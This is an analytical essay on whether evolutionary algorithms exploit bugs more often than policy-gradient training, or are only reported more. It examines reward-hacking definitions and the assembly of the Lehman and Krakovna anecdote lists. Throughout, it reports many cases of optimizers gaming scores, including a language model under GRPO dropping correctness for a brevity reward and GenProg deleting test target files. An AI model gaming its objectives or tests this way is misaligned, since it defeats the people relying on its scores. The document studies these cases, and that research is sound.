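# Do evolutionary algorithms exploit bugs more often, or are their exploits only reported more?

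## Evolutionary search, policy-gradient training and what counts as an exploit

An evolutionary algorithm varies candidate solutions at random, scores them, and builds the next round from those that scored well. Such algorithms have a reputation for earning high scores through software bugs or loopholes in the scoring rule. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from the field, many about simulated creatures and programs that did this. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), includes a number of similar stories from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Do evolutionary algorithms exploit bugs more often than policy-gradient training, a widely used branch of reinforcement learning, or have researchers just told and collected the evolutionary stories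 more eagerly?

### One step of each algorithm

The algorithms at issue mostly train a *policy*, a function that turns what a robot or game player observes into an action. The policy is now usually a neural network, and its parameters $\theta$ are a list of numbers that can run to millions. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise a *proxy score*, which only stands in for what the designers wanted. Evolutionary researchers call this score fitness, and reinforcement learning researchers call it reward.

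Genetic algorithms imitate breeding more literally than other evolutionary algorithms do. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a deliberately simple one to train Atari-playing networks with over four million parameters. The program starts each generation with about a thousand parameter vectors. It plays the game with each vector, records the scores, keeps the top few as parents and discards the rest. It then repeatedly picks a parent at random, adds Gaussian noise to all of its parameters and places the result in the new population, until one place is left. That place goes to an unmodified copy of the best individual (elitism). Because a mediocre network can score well in a single lucky game, the program chooses the best individual by replaying each of the top ten for 30 more episodes and comparing their averages. Many genetic algorithms also combine parameters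 from two parents (crossover), but this one does not. The program uses the scores only to select which vectors to copy, and never computes a direction in which to change the parameters.

Evolution strategies (ES) work differently. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made popular, there is one current parameter vector, and the population is a cloud of short-lived variants around it. The update is

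$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the parameter vector at step $t$, $n$ is the number of variants, and $\epsilon_i$ is the random noise vector for variant $i$, with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution. The number $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, $F_i$ is the score of the policy with parameters $\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far to move. The update moves $\theta$ toward each variant in proportion to its score. The noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so the contributions of the mediocre variants largely cancel and the better ones determine the direction. In practice, Salimans and colleagues replaced the raw scores with ranks, which stops one extreme score from dominating a step.

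Policy-gradient training puts the randomness in the actions and leaves the parameters alone while it gathers data. The policy gives each available action a probability, and the program samples from those probabilities. After $n$ episodes the simplest update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\mathbf{a}_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\mathbf{a}_i;\theta_t),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the sequence of actions in episode $i$, $R(\mathbf{a}_i)$ is the total reward it earned, and $p(\mathbf{a}_i;\theta_t)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to that sequence. The symbol $\nabla_\theta \log p$ is the gradient of the log-probability, meaning the direction in parameter space that makes the sequence more likely fastest. A well-rewarded episode thus pulls toward every action in it, including the ones that contributed nothing. Over many episodes those accidents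 average out.

This basic form is called REINFORCE and dates from 1992. Its best-known descendant in language-model training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them. GRPO replaces the reward with an advantage, which Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Reward Hacking* as $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/s_r$, where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with rewards above the group average become more probable, and those below it become less probable.

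### A blurred family line

It would be convenient if "evolutionary" and "gradient-based" named two separate camps, but they don't. The ES update follows from the same identity as REINFORCE. For any probability distribution $p_\theta$ over things one can sample and score, the gradient of the expected score is the expected value of the score times $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. REINFORCE applies this to a distribution over actions. ES applies it to a distribution over parameter vectors, a Gaussian centered on $\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a variant $\theta' = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$,

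$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\theta') = \frac{\theta' - \theta}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma},$$

and score times $\epsilon/\sigma$, averaged over the variants, is exactly the sum in the ES update. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, who spell out this derivation, call the algorithm "equivalent to a policy gradient algorithm", with the reservation that ranks stand in for the raw scores. Such and colleagues likewise count ES among the gradient-based methods and present their genetic algorithm as the gradient-free one.

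Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested an older variety, canonical ES, which has no gradient estimate in it. It sorts the variants by score, throws most of them away and moves to a weighted average of the rest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma\sum_{j=1}^{\mu} w_j\,\epsilon_j .$$

Now $\epsilon_1$ is the noise vector of the best variant, $\epsilon_2$ that of the runner-up, and so on to place $\mu$. The weights $w_j$ shrink with rank and add up to one. In their main experiments $\mu$ was 50 out of 798 variants. This looks much more like selection, but theorists have connected even rank-based methods of this sort to gradients. Akimoto, Nagata and colleagues (2012) showed in *Theoretical Foundation for CMA-ES from Information Geometry Perspective* that the best-known evolution strategy, which also adapts the shape of its noise, updates its distribution by a natural gradient. A natural gradient is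 corrected for how strongly each change in the parameters alters the distribution.

Reinforcement learning can also be described in evolutionary terms. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes under selection, as a description of reinforcement learning, and found that it closely tracked small language models during GRPO training. However, according to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), ordinary gradient ascent on softmax weights only approximates the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, and an exact match requires natural-gradient ascent.

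Methods with related formulas can still produce different results. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares ES and GRPO by training the same four-billion-parameter language model with each. Both methods standardized their rewards in nearly the same way and reached similar accuracy on four tasks, but when the model learned the tasks one after another, ES moved the parameters roughly 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO did. One reason to expect differences is that ES maximizes the average score of its whole population of variants, as *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) points out.

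"Evolutionary" is too coarse a category for comparing exploits. A report of an exploit by evolution strategies (ES) is weak evidence about genetic algorithms, and the ES of Salimans and colleagues is in some respects closer to REINFORCE than to either a genetic algorithm or canonical ES.

### What counts as an exploit

An *exploit* is behavior that scores highly on the stated objective in a way the objective's designers did not intend and would reject.

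Unwanted behavior counts as an exploit only if it scores highly. In the Atari game Seaquest, the ES agents of Chrabaszcz and colleagues dove to the sea floor and fired left and right until the oxygen ran out. This earned only a modest score, so the agents were stuck in a poor solution. Li and colleagues trained a small language model with equal rewards for correct answers and short answers. Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, the model dropped its working and replied "1" instead of the correct answer, 4. It still collected the reward for brevity, and over training, the combined score kept climbing while correctness collapsed, which makes this case an exploit.

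A surprising result is an exploit only if the designers reject it. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol broke with centuries of Go convention, and its makers were delighted. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that followed a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended. One evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end, which was a good solution and beat the best score the researchers had thought possible. An exploit also doesn't have to surprise anyone. An agent that farms points from a well-known bug is still exploiting it.

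The research literature has a more formal relative of this definition under the name reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward with the true reward, meaning what the designers actually care about. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected proxy score of a policy $\pi$ and $J^*(\pi)$ for its expected true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

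$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi'),$$

so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the score and makes the real outcome worse. Skalse and colleagues proved that if one considers all stochastic policies, the only way to avoid this is for one of the two rewards to be constant, that is, useless. Practically every objective is open to hacking in principle, whichever optimizer one points at it. What can differ between optimizers is how often they get there.

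A reversed ordering is a weak criterion, though, since any two mediocre policies might meet it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy that optimizes the proxy as reward hacking when its true reward falls below that of some ordinary baseline, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. This helps separate exploits from merely disappointing results. However, neither definition covers how a policy gets its reward. If a simulated creature reaches its target by passing through a wall, the definitions count this as a problem only if the true reward includes a penalty for passing through walls, and it usually doesn't.

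Dharna and colleagues classify reward hacking by whether the flaw lies in the scoring rule or in the environment. Karl Sims, who evolved block-built virtual creatures in the 1990s, encountered both kinds. His scoring rule for walking rewarded average ground speed, which produced tall, rigid creatures that simply fell over. His swimmers exploited a flaw in the environment, twitching small body parts to draw free energy from errors in the simulator's arithmetic. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds "necessarily fuzzy", and both are exploits under the definition above.

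Two robot stories from the 2018 collection are harder to reconcile with it. Both involve MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution found for each of many types of behavior.

In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up, they disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, the search found movements that hit the box at the right angle to force the fingers apart, so that the arm could hold the box firmly and carry it around. Lehman and colleagues classify this as "unintended debugging" and say that it undermined the experimenters' intent. By that description it is an exploit, because the follow-up was meant to test an arm that could not grasp. If the researchers had been studying how a damaged robot might cope, the same movement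 would have counted as a success.

In the other story, the researchers wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits to fall back on after damage, so they used MAP-Elites to search for the fastest gait for every combination of the percentage of time each foot touches the ground. For the combination with all six feet at zero percent, which they had thought impossible, the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this among "legitimate solutions". It isn't an exploit under the definition either, because a robot with ruined feet could use such a gait and nothing suggests that the team would have rejected it.

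Eight years later, Dharna and colleagues described a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet off the ground. They called this an "exploit" and likened it to the six-legged robot's gait, which the earlier paper had not labelled that way. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers. If the same people can classify one gait either way, any tally of exploits depends on who does the classifying. It is also doubtful that the hip-sliding was an exploit, since the researchers had removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell in order to see what would happen. Whether any of these cases counts as an exploit depends on the purpose of the experiment, which short anecdotes often omit.

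### Found, kept and counted

An exploit can appear in one candidate halfway through a search and be gone by the end, so the number of exploits depends on whether one counts all those that appeared during the search or only those in the final solution.

The Price equation makes the difference easy to see. Let $p$ be the share of a policy's outputs that use the exploit, and let $\bar\omega$ be the average factor by which one update multiplies the probability of those outputs. For a behavior that one can recognize from the output alone, the equation of Soubki and colleagues reduces to

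$$\Delta p = p\,(\bar\omega - 1).$$

If one output in a thousand uses the exploit and $\bar\omega$ is 1.5, the share rises to 1.5 in a thousand. If $p$ is zero, it stays at zero however much reward the exploit would bring. A neural network seldom gives any behavior a probability of exactly zero, but training can't reinforce a behavior too rare to appear in any sample. An algorithm therefore has to sample widely enough to find an exploit, and its update rule then determines whether the exploit persists.

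Update rules differ on that second point. Suppose one variant among hundreds finds a glitch that gives it a thousand times the normal score. A genetic algorithm with elitism carries that variant forward intact, provided that the glitch works again when the program replays it. Canonical ES with $\mu = 50$ gives the best variant about 8 percent of the weight in the average, so the new parameters may not trigger the glitch. ES that weights variants by raw score would move sharply toward the lucky variant, while ES that weights them by rank would give it barely more weight than the runner-up. Even a final policy may trigger an exploit only some of the time. In the game Q\*bert, a network trained with canonical ES set off a scoring bug in some evaluation runs but scored low in 22 of 30.

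Researchers remove exploits too. After Sims patched his simulator, later creatures swam and jumped within the laws of physics. Someone who inspected only those creatures would miss the several exploits that appeared in earlier runs.

The *exploit rate*, the share of a defined set of training runs in which an exploit occurs, would settle the question. Its denominator is all the runs in which an exploit could have occurred and come to light. The rate also depends on whether one counts runs or candidates. Atari runs of Such and colleagues' genetic algorithm lasted between 348 and 1,834 generations of about a thousand networks each, so one exploit in a single run can be one exploit in more than a million candidates.

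A collection of stories can't show how often exploits happen, because it includes only some of the exploits and doesn't count the total runs. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, and nobody submitted runs in which nothing odd happened. They remark that mismatches between the intended and the actual fitness function are probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, but this describes the share of surprises and is little evidence of the share of runs. If 200 evolutionary stories came from 20,000 runs and 50 policy-gradient stories came from 1,000 runs, the rates would be 1 percent and 5 percent. Policy-gradient training would then exploit bugs five times as often, even though it had a quarter as many stories.

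## How the anecdote collections were assembled

Lehman and colleagues collected stories only from digital evolution. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind started a second list that covers every kind of AI system. It includes much of the first list, so it is less representative of reported exploits than its scope suggests. Neither list was meant to measure how often exploits happen.

### A call to one field

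Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic organized *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Elizabeth Ostrowski had suggested the idea more than a decade earlier in the Digital Evolution lab at Michigan State University. The three sent a call for anecdotes to digital-evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They give the number of anecdotes as 27 in the first version, from March 2018, and 32 in the journal version of 2020. Everyone behind an accepted submission became a co-author, an arrangement the organizers took from Tim Taylor, who had tried it on an earlier paper.

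Co-authorship probably made the individual stories more reliable. The stories had mostly circulated by word of mouth, and now the people who ran the experiments told them first-hand under their own names. But only people with a good story could become co-authors, so nobody had a reason to write in about uneventful runs.

The call also had a limited reach. Lehman and colleagues say it reached both new and established researchers, but they do not say how many people received it, so the response rate cannot be calculated. The contributors were a fairly close-knit group. The journal version lists eight of its 53 authors at Michigan State, and Clune had co-written at least four of the studies behind the anecdotes.

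Reinforcement learning was outside the paper's scope, so the *inclusion probability* (the chance that an exploit already known to others enters a given collection) was zero for policy-gradient training. That scope was sensible for a paper about evolution, but it means the absence of policy-gradient stories is no evidence about how often policy-gradient training exploits bugs.

The organizers' main audience was biologists. As Lehman and colleagues tell it, biologists and others often dismissed digital evolution as "only a simulation", and researchers in the field would answer with stories like these. Stories handed down orally made weak evidence, so the organizers wanted to validate them and put them on record. They also hoped to help practitioners deal with such surprises, and they pointed out that the cases of badly chosen fitness functions were relevant to AI safety. All of these are good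 reasons to publish striking examples, and none of them calls for a representative sample. (The paper also discusses why such results had seldom appeared in print, which matters for the argument that evolution is over-reported.)

### Fewer than half of the anecdotes are exploits

The journal version sorts its anecdotes into four categories, two of which hold exploits. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where the scoring rule rewarded the wrong thing, and "unintended debugging" covers cases where the search exploited a fault in software or hardware. The other two categories are "exceeded experimenter expectations" and "convergence with biology".

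The two exploit categories contain five and six titled anecdotes, and the other two contain eight each, so 11 of the 27 titles (41 percent) are about exploits. The paper's own total is 32, presumably because some titles cover more than one story. The 11 exploit titles cover about 20 separate exploits. For example, the title about program repair covers three exploits by GenProg, a system that evolves fixes for faulty software. In one of them, a program that was supposed to sort numbers always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it counted as sorted.

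The other 16 titles are mostly about success. One describes an evolved table design that someone built and used for nearly two decades, and evolved dance music that clubs played. Another describes digital parasites that appeared, to their creator's surprise, the first time his simulated ecosystem ran without crashing. More than half of the paper's 32 cases are not about evolution cheating, so it is wrong to cite the paper as a list of 32 such cases.

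A few cases could be classified either way. Besides the disabled gripper, the debugging category includes a simulated robot arm with its main motor switched off by a bug. The arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow around so that inertia turned the whole robot. The researchers had not been looking for that solution, but it did accomplish the task they had set.

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit raises the opposite doubt. It distinguished two signal frequencies perfectly, but only at the lab's temperature and by relying on quirks of one particular chip. Lehman and colleagues classify it as a result that exceeded expectations, whereas Krakovna lists it as an exploit. Reclassifying these cases would still leave the total near 20.

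### Krakovna's list

Krakovna published her list of 30 examples in April 2018, about a month after the first version of the Lehman paper. She had merged several earlier lists, including that paper, a web page by the essayist Gwern Branwen and a blog post by Alex Irpan on the difficulties of reinforcement learning. She also opened a public form through which anyone could submit more. She put the examples into a common format, shortened some summaries and checked that each example fitted the definition. The definition covers behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, which is very close to what "exploit" means here.

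Two years later, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) put the total at around 60. A public copy of the full table, *Specification Gaming Examples*, is undated but has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Each entry has a short description, a source and usually a year, which is enough for a rough count by optimizer.

| Optimizer | Before 2010 | 2010–2015 | 2016 or later | No year | Total |
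|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 11 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 0 | 26 | 1 | 30 |
| Other | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The "other" row includes Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that won a fleet-building game by exploiting loopholes in the rules, and PlayFun, which plays old Nintendo games and once paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

Evolutionary search accounts for 40 percent of the entries and reinforcement learning for slightly more, so this version of the list is not mainly about evolution. The two families differ much more in their dates than in their totals. Among entries from before 2016, evolutionary search leads by 18 to 3. From 2016 on, reinforcement learning leads by 26 to 7, and the 7 is too high, since two of those entries are dated 2018 only because the Lehman paper was their source. One of them, a tic-tac-toe player that crashed its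 opponents by making extremely distant moves, comes from a class competition in 1997.

The shift in the table from evolution to reinforcement learning could reflect how the stories were collected as easily as a real change in which method exploits bugs more. Krakovna began collecting in 2018, so recent stories were fresh and easy to submit, while a story from the 1990s got in only if someone had preserved it for twenty years. The call to the mailing lists preserved early stories about evolution, and 7 of the 11 evolutionary entries from before 2010 name the Lehman paper as a source. Reinforcement learning had no similar call, so comparable stories from the 1990s could have been lost. The number of people using each method must also have changed over the period, but the table doesn't include that information.

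### How much of the list comes from the Lehman paper

Of the 25 evolutionary entries, 14 cite the Lehman paper as their original source or in the credits. Three more, two about the game Q\*bert and one about Thompson's circuit, also appear in the paper's later version, but other people brought them to Krakovna's list. The other eight have no connection to the paper. Four of these come from outside academic research: two from hobbyists' videos, one from a game developer's blog and one from a comment on the forum Hacker News.

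Without the 14 entries from the Lehman paper, Krakovna's list would have 48 entries, 11 of them evolutionary, and the evolutionary share would fall from 40 to 23 percent. This drop probably overstates the paper's influence, because 6 of the 14 entries are also credited to someone else. Four of those are credited to Janelle Shane, who writes about odd AI behavior, and might have reached the list through her. Removing only the eight entries without a second credit would lower the evolutionary share to 31 percent. One call to one field's mailing lists thus seems to have added between 9 and 17 percentage points to the evolutionary share.

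*Specification Gaming Examples* credits seven of the 30 reinforcement learning entries to Jan Leike, Matthew Rahtz or Ramana Kumar, who all co-wrote the 2020 post with Krakovna. Five of the seven came from Leike, and four of those describe the same kind of failure, in which an agent fools a learned model of what people want. AI safety researchers close to the compiler are well placed to notice such examples and pass them on. This favors reinforcement learning, but the table doesn't show whether it outweighs the effect of the Lehman paper.

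### Counting the same story twice

The overlap makes it easy to count one event several times. Karl Sims's creatures that fell over instead of walking, for example, appear in his own 1994 paper, in the Lehman paper and in Krakovna's list, which credits both Lehman and Shane. Adding the 20 or so exploits in the Lehman paper to the 25 evolutionary entries in the table gives about 45, but 16 of the table's entries repeat stories from the paper's two exploit categories, so there are about 30 distinct stories.

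The two lists also divide stories differently. Ten titles in the Lehman paper became 14 rows in the table. One title, about faulty simulated physics, became three rows, two for Sims's creatures and one for later soft robots. But the table has only one row for agents trained to play hide-and-seek, and that row describes four separate tricks, such as riding on a box while moving it. Counting that row's tricks separately would raise the reinforcement learning total by three.

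The reinforcement learning row also doesn't measure policy-gradient training. Only two of its 30 descriptions, those for hide-and-seek and the game Sonic, mention a policy-gradient algorithm, and both times it is Proximal Policy Optimization. Others mention different approaches, such as planning with a learned model of the environment, or refer only to an "agent". Some labels are also misleading. The entry on *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes an agent that learned to stop monsters from firing in a simulated game. It reads like ordinary reinforcement learning and is counted in that row above, but Ha and Schmidhuber used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, to train the part that chose the actions. Moving the entry would change the totals to 26 for evolutionary algorithms and 29 for reinforcement learning.

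A few entries may not be exploits by any optimizer. In one, computer-controlled ships in the game Elite Dangerous acquired extremely powerful weapons, apparently because of a networking fault. In another, an agent made a key reappear in Montezuma's Revenge, which may be a feature of the game, according to a note in the table. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable, with no objective way to separate the two.

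### From a list to a rate

An exploit has to pass several filters before it can appear in a list. Researchers have to notice it, and the chance of that is the *detection probability*. They then have to publish it or at least mention it to someone, and the chance of that is the *telling probability*. Finally, a compiler has to hear of it and accept it, which is the inclusion probability. For a family of optimizers $f$, the expected number of entries is roughly

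$$L_f = N_f\, r_f\, d_f\, t_f\, c_f ,$$

where $N_f$ is the number of runs in which an exploit could have occurred, $r_f$ is the exploit rate, and $d_f$, $t_f$ and $c_f$ are the detection, telling and inclusion probabilities. To keep things simple, this assumes at most one reported exploit per run. For evolutionary search ($E$) and reinforcement learning ($R$), the ratio of the exploit rates is then

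$$\frac{r_E}{r_R} = \frac{L_E}{L_R}\cdot\frac{N_R\, d_R\, t_R\, c_R}{N_E\, d_E\, t_E\, c_E}.$$

Krakovna's list has 25 entries from evolutionary algorithms and 30 from reinforcement learning. It doesn't record how many runs each family had or how likely an exploit was to be noticed, reported and added to the list, and the comparison of exploit rates depends heavily on these. Suppose both families had the same number of runs and researchers noticed and reported exploits equally often, but a reported evolutionary exploit was twice as likely to be added. The evolutionary exploit rate would then be about 0.4 times the reinforcement learning rate. If reinforcement learning also had ten times as many runs, the evolutionary rate would instead be about four times the reinforcement learning rate. These figures are invented, but the list doesn't rule out either set.

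The calculation can't be done for the Lehman paper. Because $c_R$ was zero, the paper would contain no reinforcement learning stories whatever the true rate was.

### "Common, rather than a rare exception"

The compilers never claimed to have compared optimizers, so none of this is a criticism of them. Lehman and colleagues conclude that the diversity and abundance of their examples suggest that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". "Surprise" here includes the evolved table and the convergences with biology as well as the exploits. They say that they offer no formal proof, and that for every story they received there are probably others that people have already forgotten.

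Researchers have plausibly forgotten some exploits, but they forget uneventful runs even more readily. Including the forgotten exploits would raise the estimated exploit rate, including the forgotten uneventful runs would lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. A field with millions of runs could produce enough surprises to fill a paper even if they were very rare.

The collection does show that exploits can't all be due to one bad simulator or one careless lab. Its stories come from the work of more than 50 researchers, and the exploits among them occurred in walking creatures, software repair, lens design and geology. Exploits also recurred within some projects, where they were clearly not flukes. Peter Krcah, who bred creatures to jump, changed his fitness function after some of them scored well just by being tall, and the next set of creatures found a loophole in the new function.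 When physicists patched an energy model that had let an evolutionary search pile all its carbon atoms onto one point, the search broke a different physical law.

However, those projects are in the collection because exploits happened in them, so they aren't a representative sample of the field. Even in those projects, an exploit wasn't always the usual outcome. Lehman and colleagues report that the tall, motionless creatures appeared only "occasionally" in Krcah's first experiments.

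One anecdote does compare evolution with another optimizer. A non-evolutionary algorithm had produced two families of lens designs that its users thought were probably optimal. An evolutionary search then beat them by a factor of two with a design that met the formal specifications but included a lens more than 20 meters thick. This is weak evidence that evolution exploits bugs more often, because it is a single comparison between results from separate studies. The anecdote was also included in the collection because the lens was absurd.

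Krakovna and colleagues also write that specification gaming is common, and point to their 60 or so examples. These examples are good evidence for their main argument, which is that an objective can be gamed in a great many ways and designers can't expect to foresee them all. But if "common" means that gaming occurs in a large share of training runs, showing this also requires the total number of runs, which is missing.

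## The case that evolutionary search exploits more

Even without counts of runs, one can argue from how the algorithms work that evolutionary search exploits bugs more often than policy-gradient training. Four features of evolutionary search could plausibly raise its exploit rate, although not every evolutionary algorithm has all four and gradient methods can share each of them to some extent. A few experiments also seem to support this view, the best known being on the Atari game Q\*bert.

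### Scoring whole episodes

An evolutionary algorithm usually gives each candidate a single score for an entire episode, regardless of when the points came or which action earned them. An exploit that yields nothing for a thousand steps and then a huge reward therefore counts as much as one that yields the same reward immediately.

Most policy-gradient training instead credits each action with the rewards that follow it, discounting distant ones. A reward $k$ steps after an action counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, of its value, so a late reward adds almost nothing to the credit for the early actions that led to it.

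Discounting is there to reduce noise. In REINFORCE, the gradient of the log-probability for an episode of $T$ steps is a sum with one random term for each action,

$$g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T ,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the action at step $t$, given what the agent observes then. The variance of this sum grows roughly in proportion to $T$. ES multiplies the episode's score by one noise vector, whether the episode lasts ten steps or ten thousand. Chrabaszcz and colleagues accordingly list long-term foresight without careful tuning of discount factors among the attractions of ES.

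Genetic algorithms, ES and canonical ES all have this property when they train on whole episodes. REINFORCE without discounting also has it, though its updates are noisier, and so does GRPO when it gives a language model one reward for a complete answer. The distinction is therefore between whole-episode scores and discounted credit, and some gradient methods use whole-episode scores, as evolution does. Whole-episode scoring also helps with legitimate solutions that are rewarded late, and it gives no advantage with exploits that are rewarded immediately, such as falling over to gain speed.

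### Noise in the parameters

Policy-gradient training tries new behavior by sampling each action separately, which tends to produce jitter. If a bug appeared only when the player pushed the joystick left for 40 decisions in a row, and the current policy went left half the time, the agent would trigger the bug in about one attempt in a trillion.

An evolutionary algorithm changes the network and then lets it play. If a mutation makes "left" the network's top choice in one part of the game, a network that always takes its top choice will go left there every time. The networks of Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose their actions this way. Three of their Q\*bert networks, trained with the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, each earned the same score in all 30 test games, even though the games began with a random number of idle steps.

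Any evolutionary algorithm that mutates a controller and adds no further randomness to its actions has this advantage. Reinforcement learning can use parameter noise too. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that Matthias Plappert and colleagues added it to reinforcement learning agents in 2017 to improve their exploration. Action noise is also less of a problem when partial progress earns reward. If ten pushes to the left already earn a few points, policy-gradient training makes "left" more probable, and longer streaks become common. Parameter noise should therefore matter most for exploits that earn nothing until they are complete. However, ES also averages over its perturbed parameters, which may disfavor exploits that need exact settings.

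### Keeping one lucky individual

Elitism lets a genetic algorithm keep a one-in-a-million exploit that averaging would dilute. In canonical ES, the amount of dilution depends on how many parents, $\mu$, go into the average. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used weights proportional to

$$\ln(\mu + 0.5) - \ln j$$

for the variant in place $j$. The top variant therefore gets about 28 percent of the total weight when $\mu$ is 10, 8 percent when it is 50 and 1.5 percent when it is 400. They tried all three of these settings, so even within one algorithm the protection for a lucky individual varied almost twentyfold.

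MAP-Elites protects odd solutions more than any of these. A candidate competes only with rivals that show the same type of behavior, so it can survive with a score that would be mediocre in the population as a whole. The six-legged robot's elbow gait, for example, only had to be faster than other gaits that kept all six feet off the ground.

The policy-gradient update has no such protection. One lucky episode makes the actions in it somewhat more probable, but the agent may never repeat them in the right order. Engineers can add some protection by saving the highest-scoring version of the policy during a run, but this preserves an exploit only once the policy uses it often enough to raise its measured score. Of the four features, this one separates genetic algorithms from policy gradients most clearly, though it separates ES from policy gradients much less because ES keeps only an average.

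### Bodies, circuits and programs

Policy-gradient training usually adjusts the controller of a robot whose body is fixed. Evolutionary researchers often let the search change the body as well, which allows exploits that changing the controller alone could not produce. For example, Peter Krcah's revised score for jumping creatures measured how high above the ground the block that started lowest rose. Lehman and colleagues describe the creature that evolved next as a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, so the foot swung high into the air. Jump scores improved nearly tenfold, although the creature never jumped. A short creature could not have scored so well this way with any controller.

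Evolutionary search has still more freedom when it designs circuits and programs. When Adrian Thompson disabled parts of his evolved chip that weren't connected to the main circuit, the chip performed worse, apparently because the circuit relied on electromagnetic coupling with those parts. In one experiment, GenProg, a program-repair system, scored programs by how closely their output matched target files. A candidate deleted the files, and the flawed test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. In another project, which limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

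This freedom probably does raise the number of exploits in evolutionary research as a whole. It is present in work on virtual creatures, evolvable hardware and genetic programming (the evolution of program code), but not in the ES and genetic algorithms that train a fixed network to play Atari games. Gradient methods can have it too. The identity behind REINFORCE holds for anything you can sample and score, including bodies and circuits, and reinforcement learning now routinely trains language models that write code.

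The choice of what to optimize is thus a *confounder*, because it differs between the two fields and itself changes the exploit rate. Giving both optimizers the same body or the same programming task would remove its effect, and the difference in exploit rates might then shrink or vanish.

### Two bugs in Q\*bert

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks on eight Atari games: Alien, BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They compared canonical ES with their own implementation of the ES of Salimans and colleagues, training three times per setting on each game. Each run took ten hours on 400 processors, but they label it "5 hours" because 800 processors would have needed half the time. In each generation, the program created 798 variants of a network with 1.7 million parameters and scored each variant after it played the game once. After each run, they tested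 the final network over 30 plays.

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. Canonical ES found two exploits in the game. In one, the agent ignored the level and baited an enemy into following it off the edge of the pyramid, which earned points for the kill. It repeated this indefinitely. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points to gain a new one. By the conference version, they had learned that a known bug keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life.

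The other exploit was new. The agent completed the first level in a particular way and then hopped about seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink and the game awarded nearly a million points by the time limit, without advancing to the second level. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly, and even the game's original developers (who had made a different version) did not know of the bug. Someone later reproduced it on an original Atari console, which rules out a fault in the emulator.

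This happened rarely, as the scores show. The table gives each final network's average score over its 30 test games, with the three runs ordered from best to worst. The one-hour figures are snapshots from earlier in training.

| Algorithm | After "1 hour" | After "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical ES, $\mu = 50$ | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| ES of Salimans and colleagues | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

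Only one of the six runs reached an average that suggests the blinking-platform bug. That average fits the report that the exploit failed in 22 of 30 test games, since eight scores of nearly a million and 22 low ones would average about 260,000. None of the one-hour snapshots has an average near that level, so a team that had stopped after an hour would have had no such exploit to report.

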